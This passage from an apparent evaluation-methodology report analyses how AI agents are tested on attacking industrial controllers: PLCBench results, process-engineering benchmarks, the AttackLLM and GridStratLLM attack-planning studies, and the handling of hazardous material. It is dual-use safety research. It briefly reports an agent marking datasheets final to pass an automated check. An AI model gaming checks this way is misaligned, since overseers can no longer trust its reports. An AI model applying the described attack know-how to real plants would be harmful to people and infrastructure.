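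The agent is also told that the task is achievable and that it shouldn't give up early. It is instructed to change one value or a small group at a time, read the value back, and then check whether the process responded. A careful engineer would investigate an unfamiliar plant this way, so part of the method comes from the scaffold, although an attacker could easily copy those instructions.

After the run, a program decides which of six stages the agent reached. The agent can't see the stages, and its own claims of success don't count. The program uses four records that the agent can't control: a log of its actions, a recording of the network traffic, a list of the PLC values that the process actually uses, and a trace of the process sampled ten times a second. Only the process trace counts as evidence of a physical effect. Since no person or language model does the grading, the same records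 always produce the same result.

The researchers ran two checks on each pairing. They first left the process alone for an hour to confirm that it entered neither the disturbed state nor the target state, since an agent could otherwise get credit for something that would have happened anyway. They then ran a script with the values to change already specified, to confirm that the target was reachable. The script succeeded in all 16 pairings and never took more than about six minutes, so an hour is plenty for an agent with the right plan.

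### Where the runs stopped

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 240 | |
| Found the PLC's service | 191 | 79.6% |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 74.3% |
| Wrote data to the PLC | 141 | 99.3% |
| Wrote to a value that the process uses | 137 | 97.2% |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 83.9% |
| Held the target state for 30 seconds | 75 | 65.2% |

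Most of the losses come at the beginning and the end. Agents that could read from a PLC could nearly always change something relevant, so the fourth stage, a write to a value that the process uses, is a natural place to divide the chain:

P(relevant write) = 137/240 ≈ 57.1%

P(target held given relevant write) = 75/137 ≈ 54.7%

The 57.1%, called the access rate below, mostly measures intrusion skill. The 54.7%, called the conversion rate, mostly measures whether the agent could control the process. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success rate of 31.3%.

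The results for the different processes support this division. Under the conveyor-belt test, changing the process should not affect intrusion, and it barely affected access, with agents making a relevant write in 33 to 36 of the 60 runs on every process. The share of those runs in which agents also held the target varied much more: 74% on the single tank, 56% on each of the two processes involving heat, and 33% on the four linked tanks.

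The access figures are a limited test. As the next results show, two of the PLCs were easy for nearly every model and two were impossible for most, so the process could make little difference to the figures. A relevant write also doesn't prove that the agent understood what it was changing, because it could have tried values until one happened to be on the list.

Upsetting a process was easier than controlling it. Of the agents that made a relevant write, 84% disturbed the process for at least five seconds, but only 55% held the target. If Zhou and colleagues had counted any such disturbance as a success, the overall success rate would have been 48% instead of 31%. Assante and Lee ranked the difficulty of industrial attacks in the same order, although neither disturbing the process nor holding the target in PLCBench amounts to damage.

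### GPT-5.5 and the other four models

More than half of the 75 successes came from one model.

| Model | Made a relevant write | Then held the target | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40 of 48 (83%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 of 48 (60%) | 15 of 29 (52%) | 31% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 23 of 48 (48%) | 9 of 23 (39%) | 19% |
| Sonnet 5 | 22 of 48 (46%) | 8 of 22 (36%) | 17% |
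| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 of 48 (48%) | 5 of 23 (22%) | 10% |
| All except GPT-5.5 | 97 of 192 (51%) | 37 of 97 (38%) | 19% |

GPT-5.5 failed mostly at gaining access, with eight of its ten failures coming before it had made a relevant write. Perfect access would have raised its success rate from 79% to 95% at the same conversion rate, while perfect conversion would have raised it only to 83% at the same access rate.

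Conversion limited the other four models, taken together, more than access did. Perfect access would have raised their success rate from 19% to 38%, while perfect conversion would have raised it to 51%. Even with perfect access, Gemini would have failed about half the time and the other three more than half the time. A developer of one of these models who looked only at the overall score might miss this and conclude that the model's main protection was the difficulty of communicating with PLCs.

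The 51% access rate for these four models averages very different results on different PLCs. They made a relevant write in 90 of 96 runs on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, but in only 7 of 96 on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs, and all seven were Gemini's. Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 did not get a single reading from the two harder PLCs in 72 runs. The access rate therefore depends on which PLCs are tested, and access would have seemed a minor obstacle if all four had been like the Siemens and Schneider ones.

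The two hard PLCs stopped the agents at different points. All 60 runs on the Beckhoff PLC found its service, but only 12 read data from it. On the Mitsubishi PLC, only 12 runs found the service, and all 12 then read data. The researchers' own script worked on both PLCs, so faulty equipment can't explain the failures. The protocol may not be the only reason for them, because the PLCs also differ in their internal software and in how well public libraries support them.

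Refusals probably explain little of the gap, although Zhou and colleagues counted them as failures. The three models that never got through the hard PLCs read data in every run on the easy ones, with the same instructions and harmful objectives. Most of the agents that stalled on the Beckhoff PLC also used all 100 actions, which a model that refused wouldn't have done.

The models differed most clearly in their ability to control a process on the four linked tanks. The target requires one tank to be unusually full while another stays within an ordinary range, and the tanks affect each other. GPT-5.5 held this disturbed state in all eight runs in which it made a relevant write, and the other models did so in 3 of 25. In one run on the Schneider PLC, GPT-5.5 had data after three actions and had changed a relevant value after eight. It then spent 40 more actions adjusting the process and watching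 the response before it succeeded. In a run on the Siemens PLC, Sonnet 5 changed a relevant value by action 16, then spent most of its remaining actions writing values and observing the response without even reaching the disturbed state. Zhou and colleagues picked these two runs as examples, so they don't show how common the difference was.

GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in all 16 pairings and in all three runs in nine of them. A model with the same 79% chance of success on every run would, on average, succeed in all three runs in about eight pairings, because 0.79³ is about 0.5. The researchers take the results as a sign that success was uneven across pairings, but the results don't show much variation beyond luck. Three runs per pairing could easily miss real differences, though.

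### Changing one barrier at a time

The main results show that runs fail at both barriers. Two further experiments tested whether the barriers can move separately.

To test the access barrier, the researchers replaced the four PLCs with one software PLC for every process, using the same protocol as the Schneider device. All 60 runs on it made a relevant write, but only 30 (50%) went on to hold the target, slightly below the 54.7% of runs that did so after a relevant write on the real PLCs. Overall success rose from 31% to 50% because more agents reached the later stages, though they handled the process no better once there.

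This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a simpler interface, because it also replaces real hardware with software, and six of the 60 runs used different versions of Gemini and Kimi from the main study. All six succeeded, so leaving them out lowers the conversion rate to 24 of 54, or 44%, though part of that drop is because all six were on the single tank, the easiest process. Easier access didn't raise conversion whether or not those six runs are included.

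The other experiment gave agents richer process readings, including intermediate physical quantities, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent values. It used only the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, where access was already easy, and left out the single tank. The 90 runs had the same mix of models, PLCs and processes as 90 runs from the main study.

| | Ordinary readings | Richer readings |
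|---|---|---|
| Read data from the PLC | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Made a relevant write | 86 of 90 | 89 of 90 |
| Then held the target | 38 of 86 (44.2%) | 57 of 89 (64.0%) |

Here access stayed almost the same and conversion rose by about 20 percentage points. All the gain came from the four weaker models, whose conversion went from 20 of 68 to 39 of 71, because GPT-5.5 had already succeeded in all 18 of its runs with the ordinary readings.

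The extra readings helped most on the process that links level and temperature, where successes rose from 13 to 24. On the four linked tanks, successes rose only from 9 to 12. Agents on the level-and-temperature process may have mostly lacked information about what was happening, while the four tanks also required them to work out how to balance several changes at once. This is only a guess, because the numbers for each process are small.

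These gains suggest that conversion depends on how much of the process the agent can see as well as on its engineering skill, so a low rate may reflect a lack of either. An intruder who had also got into a plant's historian or operator screens might have the richer readings, which would make a weak model more dangerous than its ordinary score suggests. Zhou and colleagues sensibly conclude that plant owners shouldn't automatically let everyone who can see detailed process data change anything.

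The two barriers can therefore change independently, but the underlying skills may still be related. GPT-5.5 ranked first on both, and Gemini ranked second. General ability, such as writing better test programs or keeping track of earlier results, probably helps with both. Still, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 gained access at the same rate, but Kimi turned that access into a sustained physical effect nearly twice as often. With 23 runs each, that difference could be due to chance.

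### Why conversion rates are hard to compare

Splitting a score into access and conversion introduces selection bias, because the runs that get past a hard barrier aren't a representative sample of all runs. The table below gives the conversion rate on the two easy PLCs and the two hard ones.

| Model | Siemens and Schneider (easy) | Beckhoff and Mitsubishi (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
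| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 22 (59%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| The other three | 22 of 68 (32%) | No runs got this far |
| All models | 58 of 114 (51%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

Neither of the two models that got through the hard-to-access PLCs was better at controlling processes through them, although the bottom row suggests that such PLCs make control easier. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both kinds of PLC. Gemini did worse on the hard ones, though seven runs are too few to be sure of that.

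The combined rate rises only because the mix of models changes. If qₘ is model m's own conversion rate and wₘ is its share of the runs that got through, the combined rate is

q = Σ wₘqₘ

GPT-5.5 produced 21% of the runs that got through the easy PLCs and 70% of those that got through the hard ones. Most of the weaker models failed to get through the hard PLCs, so the conversion rate among the runs that did was close to GPT-5.5's.

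In an extreme case, the researchers moved the software PLC's service to an unusual network port for some extra runs on the four linked tanks. Only three of five agents could read any data, and all three then held the target. In the ordinary version of the test, 5 of 15 held it. Moving the service surely didn't make the tanks easier to control. With so few runs the difference could be luck, but it would also appear if only strong models could get past the port change.

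Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare patients who are still alive partway through a trial. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* describes an imagined trial of a treatment that halves the death rate at every point, both for patients with other illnesses and for those without. Yet across all patients, the ratio of the treated death rate to the untreated one moves away from one half over time. The treatment keeps more of the sicker patients alive, so the treated and untreated survivors stop being comparable.

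A balanced design doesn't prevent this. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that even in a randomised trial, treatment and other risk factors become linked among the survivors, though they were independent at the start. PLCBench was also balanced, with 12 runs by each model on each PLC, but among the runs that made a relevant write, the type of PLC and the strength of the model were linked.

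The conversion rate on the software PLC was 50%, slightly lower than the 54.7% on the real PLCs, but the two figures weight the models differently. All 60 runs on the software PLC gained controller access, so each model counted equally, while GPT-5.5 made up 29% of the runs that gained access on the real PLCs. Weighting the models equally lowers the rate on the real PLCs to about 49%. This removes the apparent drop and strengthens the conclusion that changing the interface did not affect conversion.

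Even with equal weighting, the conversion rate can be biased in either direction. The runs in which a given model gets through may be the ones where it happened to work especially well, which would raise the rate. A hard PLC can lower the rate by using up the agent's actions. Agents that found the Mitsubishi PLC's service typically needed 37 or 38 of their 100 actions to do so, which left fewer for working on the process. No conversion rate can be calculated for Sonnet 5 on the hard PLCs, because it never got through.

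The simplest solution within PLCBench is to compare models only on the Siemens and Schneider PLCs, where 114 of 120 runs made a relevant write, which left little filtering. GPT-5.5 turned 96% of its runs with such a write into a sustained physical effect, and the other four models together did so in 39% of theirs. GPT-5.5's advantage in process control is therefore real, at least on these four processes.

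Evaluators could also give every agent a working connection to the PLC and start the test there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) discusses an earlier use of this approach, in which researchers started agents ten times from a prepared state at each milestone of a task. It warns that agents may behave differently when they start from a prepared state than when they reach that state themselves, and cites evidence that estimates made this way can understate success on the full task. In PLCBench, an agent that worked out the connection itself would have learned something about the PLC. A prepared start removes the filter, but the agent then lacks that knowledge unless the evaluator supplies it.

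### How far the results apply to a real plant

Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers once needed detailed knowledge of the target in advance, but a capable agent can now recover part of it by interacting with the target. This directly challenges Green and colleagues' claim that attackers must painstakingly build process comprehension at each site. GPT-5.5 had no control program and no labels for the PLC's values, yet its successful runs typically took about 38 actions.

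The challenge holds for small processes. The largest one in PLCBench has four tanks and two pumps, all controlled by one PLC. An agent can search such a system by changing a value and watching what happens. In a refinery with thousands of values and many controllers, the same search would take far longer, and many changes would have no visible effect or an effect somewhere the agent wasn't looking.

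No operators were watching, so an agent could also disturb the process repeatedly without consequences while learning how it behaved. At a real plant, staff could end such an experiment after the first strange reading. PLCBench does not test whether an agent can learn about a process without anyone noticing, which Green and colleagues considered the harder task.

The researchers did another part of the engineering before the agent started. They chose the abnormal state, told the agent what it was, and confirmed that the control program's protections didn't prevent it. They point out that these gaps in protection are in their own test programs, not in the manufacturers' products. An attacker at a real plant would have to do this engineering themselves, and a separate safety instrumented system might prevent them from reaching any harmful state.

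Holding a simulated tank at the wrong level for 30 seconds also isn't damage. The simulator doesn't model metal fatigue, burst pipes or any other equipment failure, and the researchers say they didn't evaluate equipment damage, effects across a whole plant, operators' responses or any of the defences they propose. A successful run therefore shows only a sustained disruption. It provides no direct evidence about engineered destruction, although the ability to hold a process in the wrong state could be part of what that requires.

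The PLCs accepted writes from any agent that could communicate with them, so that stage stopped almost no agents. This assumption is realistic for some plants. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) reports that attackers have used AI to write tools that can read and change the memory of Siemens PLCs exposed to the internet, helped by default or weak passwords. The affected products include the S7-300, the Siemens model in PLCBench. The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation, so their warning supports the benchmark's assumption about access but adds no evidence about physical effects. A plant that restricted which values each connection could change would add a barrier partway through the attack, and PLCBench doesn't estimate how many agents would get past it.

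Some of the limits make the models look weaker than they are. GPT-5.5 had 28 successes after 50 actions and 38 after 100, so allowing more actions might have added a few more. The newer Astra models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range would probably do better on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi PLCs. GPT-5.5 already turns controller access into a sustained physical effect 95% of the time, so a model much better at process engineering would score nearly the same, and only harder processes could show the difference.

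## Testing process engineering without any intrusion

Evaluators can also test process-engineering skill without a network by giving a model tasks that plant engineers do, such as diagnosing faults or reviewing a design for hazards. These tasks draw on much of the knowledge an attacker would need. A model has little reason to refuse them, and most of the answers are harmless.

### Linking sensors to failures

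In *FailureSensorIQ*, Constantinides, Patel and colleagues (2025) generated 8,296 multiple-choice questions about ten kinds of machine, including pumps, compressors and transformers. A typical question asks which sensor would give early warning of a particular failure, or which failure a particular sensor would reveal. The answers come from international standards.

OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the 2,667 questions with one correct answer, at 60.4%. Three reliability engineers averaged 60.2% on a sample of 80 questions. An industrial data scientist scored 21% on one half of the sample and 43% on the other. The questions therefore seem to require engineering knowledge, though this comparison includes only one data scientist.

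The models' scores were sensitive to how the questions were presented. When the researchers reordered and relabelled the options and had another language model reword the questions, o1's score fell to 44.2%. Part of the drop came from o1 selecting wrong answers alongside the right one about twice as often as before.

With ten options per question, o1 scored only 5.74%, below the 10% expected from picking one at random. The prompt didn't say how many answers to choose, and o1 chose 3.7 on average. Its choices included the right answer 41% of the time, barely more than the 37% expected from picking that many at random. The added options may have been faulty, since o1's knowledge had helped it with up to five options and it's hard to see why more wrong ones would change that.

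All of these models are now old, and developers can also train models for the test. In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) substantially improved a small open-weight model's score by fine-tuning it for these questions. A high score could therefore reflect training on the question format as well as a broader understanding of machines.

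### Diagnosing a plant from its data

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that engineers have used since 1993 to test control and fault-detection methods. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven current models numerical summaries of 150 simulated runs, along with a description of the plant's variables and five possible faults. For each run, the models had to decide whether the plant was running normally or, if not, which fault it had, so random guessing would score about 17%.

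The table gives the models' scores, worked out from Kim's published counts, and the score of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

| Diagnosed by | Correct out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 125 (83%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 (77%) |
| Kimi K3 | 94 (63%) |
| Qwen 3.8 | 93 (62%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91 (61%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 82 (55%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 (53%) |
| Logistic regression | 125 (83%) |

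Opus 5.5 did well to match the regression, which had learned from 300 labelled runs of the same simulator, because the language models had no labelled examples. The table probably understates what these models can do, since they ran at a low reasoning setting. When Kim retested four of them at a higher setting, their average rose by about 5 points.

But the regression uses no knowledge of chemistry, so its score shows that pattern-matching is enough to diagnose these faults when there are labelled examples to learn from. An evaluator who wants to test process knowledge should therefore withhold the examples and measure how much the description of the plant improves diagnosis. *TraceBench* (2026) uses this kind of design on three simulated mechanical systems, varying the noise, the labelled examples and the agents' access to a description of the system. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify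 Appliance Faults?* (2026) adds a measure of how inefficiently an agent reaches its diagnosis, which accuracy scores leave out.

Kim also gave the language models the regression's answers. Their average rose from 65% to 77%, still below the regression alone. The models rejected nearly half of the answers that would have corrected a mistake, and Opus 5.5 rejected all 15 such answers it was given. A model with access to a good engineering tool may still do worse than the tool alone, so evaluators should test the model and tool together as well as separately.

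### Reviewing a design for hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. The team then checks whether the existing safeguards are enough. A HAZOP is probably the ordinary engineering task closest to planning an attack, because it links a change in the process to its consequences.

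Researchers have tried language models on this kind of work since at least 2023. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) assessed ChatGPT's suggestions for three versions of a simple system and concluded that it might help human analysts. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported high accuracy on tasks from STPA, another standard method, using analyses that engineers and researchers had written for real systems.

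*SAFARI* (2026) is a harder version of the test that uses confidential-style industrial material instead of simple examples. It compares several frontier models on real hazard analyses from the car industry. The models have to describe hazardous events, rate their severity, and estimate how long a system can tolerate a fault before it becomes dangerous. The last task concerns safety margins, which multiple-choice tests of sensors and failures mostly leave out.

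Models can now produce a hazard study for a whole plant, but the size of a study doesn't show how good it is. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) describes an agent's HAZOP of an ammonia plant, with 67 deviations and 72 scenarios, which no human team has reviewed. A reviewer also found that equipment datasheets had been marked as final to pass an automated check, although the rules required them to stay drafts until someone had checked them.

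An evaluator could score hazard reviews objectively by removing a few safeguards from the design of a fictional plant and counting how many of the omissions the model notices. The evaluator would also have to count false alarms, since a model could catch every omission by flagging every part of the design.

### Keeping a simulated plant running

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested whether language models could keep a simulated plant running after something broke. The plant has a chemical reactor and a distillation column, which separates the product from the leftover raw material. Each of the 20 scenarios introduces one or more faults, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. The language model can start spare pumps and adjust targets within limits, but it can't override the plant's protective system.

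Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. Three small models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) reduced the number of stops to between 5 and 8 when the researchers added a check on each proposed action.

A fourth and even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops when its proposals weren't checked. Fixed rules about permitted actions and evidence reduced that to 7, but having the model judge its own proposals raised it to 15.

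The best of these results leave little room for improvement, so frontier models would need a harder test. In four of the scenarios, none of the single actions the researchers evaluated would have saved the plant. If combinations of actions wouldn't have saved it either, 5 stops is only one more than the minimum.

Much of the success probably came from the scaffold, which detected the fault, looked up related equipment in a plant database, and gave the model a list of possible responses. The simulation also paused while the model chose a response, whereas a real plant would keep running. An evaluator could measure the model's contribution by comparing its results with those of a simple program that takes its place and picks the first suggested response.

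### Research that asked for attacks

Two research projects gave language models most of what an intruder would have had to steal and asked them for ways to attack a physical process. The projects focused on the process itself, unlike written attack plans such as those in the Frenos study, which mostly concerned gaining access.

*AttackLLM* (Ahmed, 2025) used recorded data and design documents from a small water-treatment plant that a Singapore university built for research. Two AI agents worked out which relationships between sensor readings and equipment should always hold in normal operation, one from the data and the other from the documents. A third agent checked these rules against the data, and the first two then used them to propose attacks. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft Copilot.

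Ahmed compared the two models' proposals with each other and with 36 attacks that human experts had designed for the same plant. The models proposed 159 attacks, of which he counted 120 as valid. In the first of the plant's six stages, the models reproduced nine of the experts' ten attacks and added 20 new ones.

He concluded that the models had surpassed the experts in quality and quantity, but the numbers support only the claim about quantity. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *GridStratLLM*, point out that AttackLLM worked offline on a recorded dataset, so it couldn't show how the plant would respond to a new attack. The experts had operated the plant for five days, which limited how many attacks they could try. The plant's published data also included the experts' attacks, so the models may have copied some of them instead of working them out.

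Kellerer and Hagenmeyer ran their models' plans on a hardware-in-the-loop testbed at KIT, which represents three small renewable power plants. They gave the models the attacker's access and expert knowledge of the network and its signals, and a program picked the unsafe state at random. The model could make up to 25 requests for information, such as recent signal values, and then had ten attempts to submit a plan that passed automatic checks. Separate software then carried out the plan.

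This design removes nearly all the intrusion from the model's task. It also removes some of the engineering, because someone else has already identified the unsafe states. The four models were GPT-5.3-Codex, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting dataset covers about 24 hours and contains 436 attacks, 212 of them coordinated.

Neither number measures engineering skill. The 436 figure counts attacks carried out rather than unsafe states reached. The share of Sonnet 4.6's attacks that were coordinated was 90% in one session and 50% in another, so it isn't a stable property of the model.

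Kellerer and Hagenmeyer evaluated the plans with two network monitors. These examine connections between machines rather than the physical values they carry, so evading them is weak evidence that an operator would have noticed nothing wrong. An evaluator could measure engineering skill on such a testbed by recording how often the plant reached the chosen state and comparing that rate with the rate for randomly generated plans that passed the same checks.

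### What a simulator leaves out

Most of these tests depend on a simulator, so their scores can't be more reliable than the simulator itself. Researchers can compare results by using a standard plant model such as Tennessee Eastman, but only if they use the same version. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice to plant operators, recommends fixing one tested version because different implementations can behave differently. Standard plant models are also public, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of their faults.

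A reduced-order model is a simplified simulation that keeps only the variables that matter most for a particular question. The earlier equation for the heated tank, dT/dt = u/C, is an extreme example with one variable. It treats all the water as equally warm, although in a real tank the top is usually warmer than the bottom. Reduced-order models run fast enough for thousands of tests, but they are reliable only in the conditions their designers had in mind.

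A digital twin should be more accurate for its own plant, but it has to be updated as the plant's sensors drift and pipes clog. Vyas and Mercangöz used an exact copy of their simulated plant as the twin, so it didn't need updating. This was reasonable for comparing ways of checking an agent's actions, but a real twin would make errors that theirs couldn't.

Even accurate process simulations usually leave out the condition of the equipment. The OperAItor plant has 113 variables for quantities such as the liquid, energy and pressure in each part, but none of its state variables tracks wear on a pump or fatigue in a pipe. Pumps fail only when a scenario specifies it, so an agent could misuse a healthy pump for hours without breaking it. Such a simulator therefore can't show whether an attacker knows how to destroy a machine.

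Simulators can also reward a model for something impossible. If the heated tank starts at 20°C, the equation above makes the water about 17 degrees warmer every hour at full power. After eight hours the simulated water is at 157°C and still liquid, while water in a real open tank would have started boiling long before. A model could get this result without intending to cheat, just by trying things until its score went up.

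Numerical failures create a similar loophole. OperAItor counts a run as a plant stop if the simulator can't solve its equations, although it records these cases separately from protective shutdowns. This rule is cautious when the agent is trying to keep the plant running, but in a test where the agent is supposed to upset the plant, it would reward the agent for crashing the simulator.

Evaluators can close most of these loopholes by invalidating any run that leaves the conditions for which the simulator is accurate. They can also repeat each successful run on several versions of the simulator with slightly different physical properties. A result that appears in only one version probably depends on a quirk of the simulator. Reading the logs would help too, as it would for a cyber range.

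### A proxy for damage

None of these tests is designed to destroy real industrial machinery, because that would be expensive and dangerous. Forescout's controller was ruined by accident. Every score is therefore based on a proxy, something easier to measure than damage.

The most defensible proxy is how long a process stays outside a safe envelope, meaning the range of conditions that qualified engineers have certified as safe for the equipment. If a test lasts for a time T, the score is

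f = (time outside the envelope) / T

This doesn't require guessing when a machine would break. Evaluators should keep the protective systems switched on and choose T before the test. Misra and colleagues similarly don't let the system under test shorten the period, because the system could then leave out delayed consequences.

Time alone doesn't show how far the process went outside. Vyas and Mercangöz also calculate a margin, which for an upper limit is

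m = (L − x) / (L − x₀)

Here x is the current value, x₀ is the normal value and L is the limit. The margin is 1 in normal operation, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it.

Suppose the heated tank normally runs at 50°C and engineers have certified it up to 80°C. In a one-hour test, one model keeps the water at 81°C for 30 minutes, and another keeps it at 95°C for 6 minutes. The tank is outside the envelope for 50% of the first test, with a lowest margin of −0.03, and for 10% of the second, with a lowest margin of −0.5. Which is worse depends on the tank, so evaluators should report both numbers.

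Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student pilot at Stanford University, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It had four models look for security flaws in a simulated water plant without disrupting it. An automatic check every 20 seconds tested whether the plant still worked and whether its chemicals were at safe levels. Claude Haiku was counted as making only one unsafe change, but the plant passed just 17% of its checks. A count of unsafe actions alone would have made the run look almost harmless. Each model had only one run, so the result is weak evidence about Claude Haiku in general.

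The word "certified" also sets a high standard. Vyas and Mercangöz state that they defined their plant's protective responses for the benchmark rather than deriving them from a formal hazard study. An evaluator can still use such limits to compare models on the same simulator, but shouldn't treat crossing one as evidence that a real plant would be in danger.

Even a properly certified envelope is only a rough guide to damage. Engineers leave a safety margin, so equipment often survives a short time outside the envelope, and the proxy would then overstate the danger. Slow wear can also ruin a machine while every measured value stays in its normal range, which the proxy would miss.

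### Whether good engineering shows an ability to cause harm

A fair objection is that passing an engineering test doesn't show that a model could sabotage a plant. Engineers diagnose faults without knowing how to defeat a safety system, and a model can pick the right sensor from a list without planning anything. An attacker also has to find a harmful state that the plant's designers overlooked and reach it before the operators react, both with incomplete information. None of the benign tests above covers all of that.

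The usual reply is that these tests bound the ability even if they don't demonstrate it. Engineered destruction requires process knowledge by definition, so

P(engineered destruction) ≤ P(sufficient process knowledge)

A model that can't distinguish a plant with a failed pump from one running normally is unlikely to design an attack that depends on the difference, so low scores are more informative than high ones.

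The inequality is sound, but a benchmark score isn't the same as the probability on its right-hand side. A plant operator has to keep every important variable within its limits, while an attacker may need to push only one outside them. A model could therefore fail a control test and still know enough to do damage. The bound also doesn't apply to accidental damage, which requires no process knowledge.

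A low score may also not last. Damarla and Zhu's small model improved substantially with training, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. For such models, a convincing upper bound would require a serious attempt to raise the score through fine-tuning and better tools.

For the best current models, the bound is already too loose to be reassuring. Opus 5.5 diagnosed 83% of the Tennessee Eastman runs without labelled examples, and much weaker models kept the OperAItor plant running in most scenarios. These results make it hard to argue that a lack of basic process knowledge would stop the models from wrecking a plant, though they don't show that the models could do it.

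Evaluators could measure how closely benign scores track the ability to manipulate a process by giving the same models both kinds of test. The published results can't show this, because Kim's seven models and PLCBench's five have only Sonnet 5 in common. If the scores were closely correlated, evaluators could use benign tests routinely and save the hazardous ones for models that do well on them.

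### Handling hazardous test material

Evaluators will still need to ask a model directly for a harmful plan to answer some questions, and a good plan could help a real attacker. They can reduce this risk by using a fictional plant. OperAItor, for instance, uses deliberately unrealistic chemistry, in which the reaction takes place as a liquid at a much lower temperature than in industry. A plan for such a plant would be hard to use elsewhere, although the general method might still apply.

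Someone who knows the process should judge whether a plan would work. The data scientist's scores on FailureSensorIQ suggest that technical ability in a neighbouring field isn't enough. Several experts should score each plan separately before they discuss it, because even experts disagree. On FailureSensorIQ's multiple-choice questions, the agreement between three of the engineers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts would probably disagree more about open-ended plans.

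Using language models to grade dangerous answers could reduce the number of people who see them, but the models' grading needs to be tested first. Llama 3.2 3B did worse when it judged its own proposals than when nobody checked them. A larger model would probably judge better, but it might still miss the same errors as the model it was grading. Where a simulator can check the outcome, its measurements are better evidence than another model's grade.

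Ahmed planned to put all of AttackLLM's attack patterns on a website, and Kellerer and Hagenmeyer published both their attack framework and their dataset. They had a good reason to share this material, since defenders need examples of attacks to train detection systems and have very few. But these systems can be trained on recordings of attacks without the software that plans new ones, so researchers could publish the recordings and give the planning software only to people with a legitimate use for it.

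The same division would work for evaluations. Benign questions and simulators could be public, except for a set held back so that models can't be trained on the answers. Harmful prompts and the plans they produce could be kept on an isolated system that only the graders could access, and deleted by a set date.

Published results could then give aggregate figures, such as the share of runs that left the safe envelope and how long they stayed outside it. If a category contains only one or two scenarios, readers could work out from these figures which weakness the model had found, but combining small categories avoids this.

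Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a total such as Ahmed's figure of 120 valid attacks, because they can't see what was counted. An independent reviewer with access to the restricted material could regrade a random sample and publish how often the two sets of grades agreed.

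## How the tests compare and how to separate the two skills

A test can't measure anything that the evaluator gives the model in advance. The table below therefore shows what each main test gave the model and what it left the model to work out.

| Test | What the model gets | What it must work out | Success means | Skill a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, AISI | A foothold in the network | A route through IT systems to the control system, and how to attack it | Completing all seven steps | Mostly intrusion, but the total can't separate the two |
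| Booz Allen's factory, as told by Help Net Security | The boundaries of the networks | Devices, weaknesses and a way into the control zone | Meeting a set objective, such as moving a robotic arm | Intrusion |
| Controller exploit, Forescout | An exploit for a similar PLC, firmware, a real PLC and an expert's help | How to adapt the exploit | Running code on the PLC | Intrusion |
| Dragos contest | Files and recorded traffic | Hidden answers | Correct answers | Intrusion and defensive analysis |
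| Frenos attack plans | The target, existing access and a list of actions | A workable order of actions | A plan that reaches its objective in a simulation | Planning an intrusion |
| CritBench live tasks, Keppler and colleagues | Permission to read from and write to a device | The right command and value | A correct answer or a changed device | Control of devices |
| PLCBench, Zhou and colleagues | A network connection to a PLC, the type of process and a target state | The protocol, the relevant values and how to hold the target | Holding the target for 30 seconds | Either, depending on the stage |
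| GridStratLLM | Access, expert knowledge of the signals and an unsafe state | A plan to reach that state | A plan that passes automatic checks | Mostly process engineering |
| OperAItor | A simulated plant with a fault and a list of responses | Which response to choose | Keeping the plant running | Process engineering |
| Tennessee Eastman diagnosis | Summaries of plant data | Which fault occurred | A correct diagnosis | Process knowledge |
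| FailureSensorIQ | Multiple-choice questions | Which sensor reveals which failure | A correct choice | Process knowledge |

Six of the eleven tests mostly measure whether a model can get into a network or control a device. Only PLCBench, GridStratLLM and OperAItor are known to have a simulated process that responds to the model's decisions, though Cooling Tower may have one too. None of the tests scores lasting damage to equipment, and the only such damage in any of them was accidental, to a PLC in Forescout's test.

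The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 got stuck on Cooling Tower's IT steps, yet the same model held the target in 79% of its PLCBench runs, which begin with a connection to the controller. That access may explain part of the gap, but the two tests also differ in their processes, tools, goals and budgets, any of which could contribute. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 would have finished Cooling Tower if it had started with controller access. To measure the effect of access alone, an evaluator has to change only the access and keep the plant the same.

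### Scoring the stages of an attack

Some evaluators already score the parts of an attack separately. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, describes a way to rate how difficult each step of an attack scenario would be for a person. Before any model attempts the scenario, its designers give each step separate scores for vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, avoiding detection and social engineering. They score a sixth capability, planning and orchestration, once for the whole scenario.

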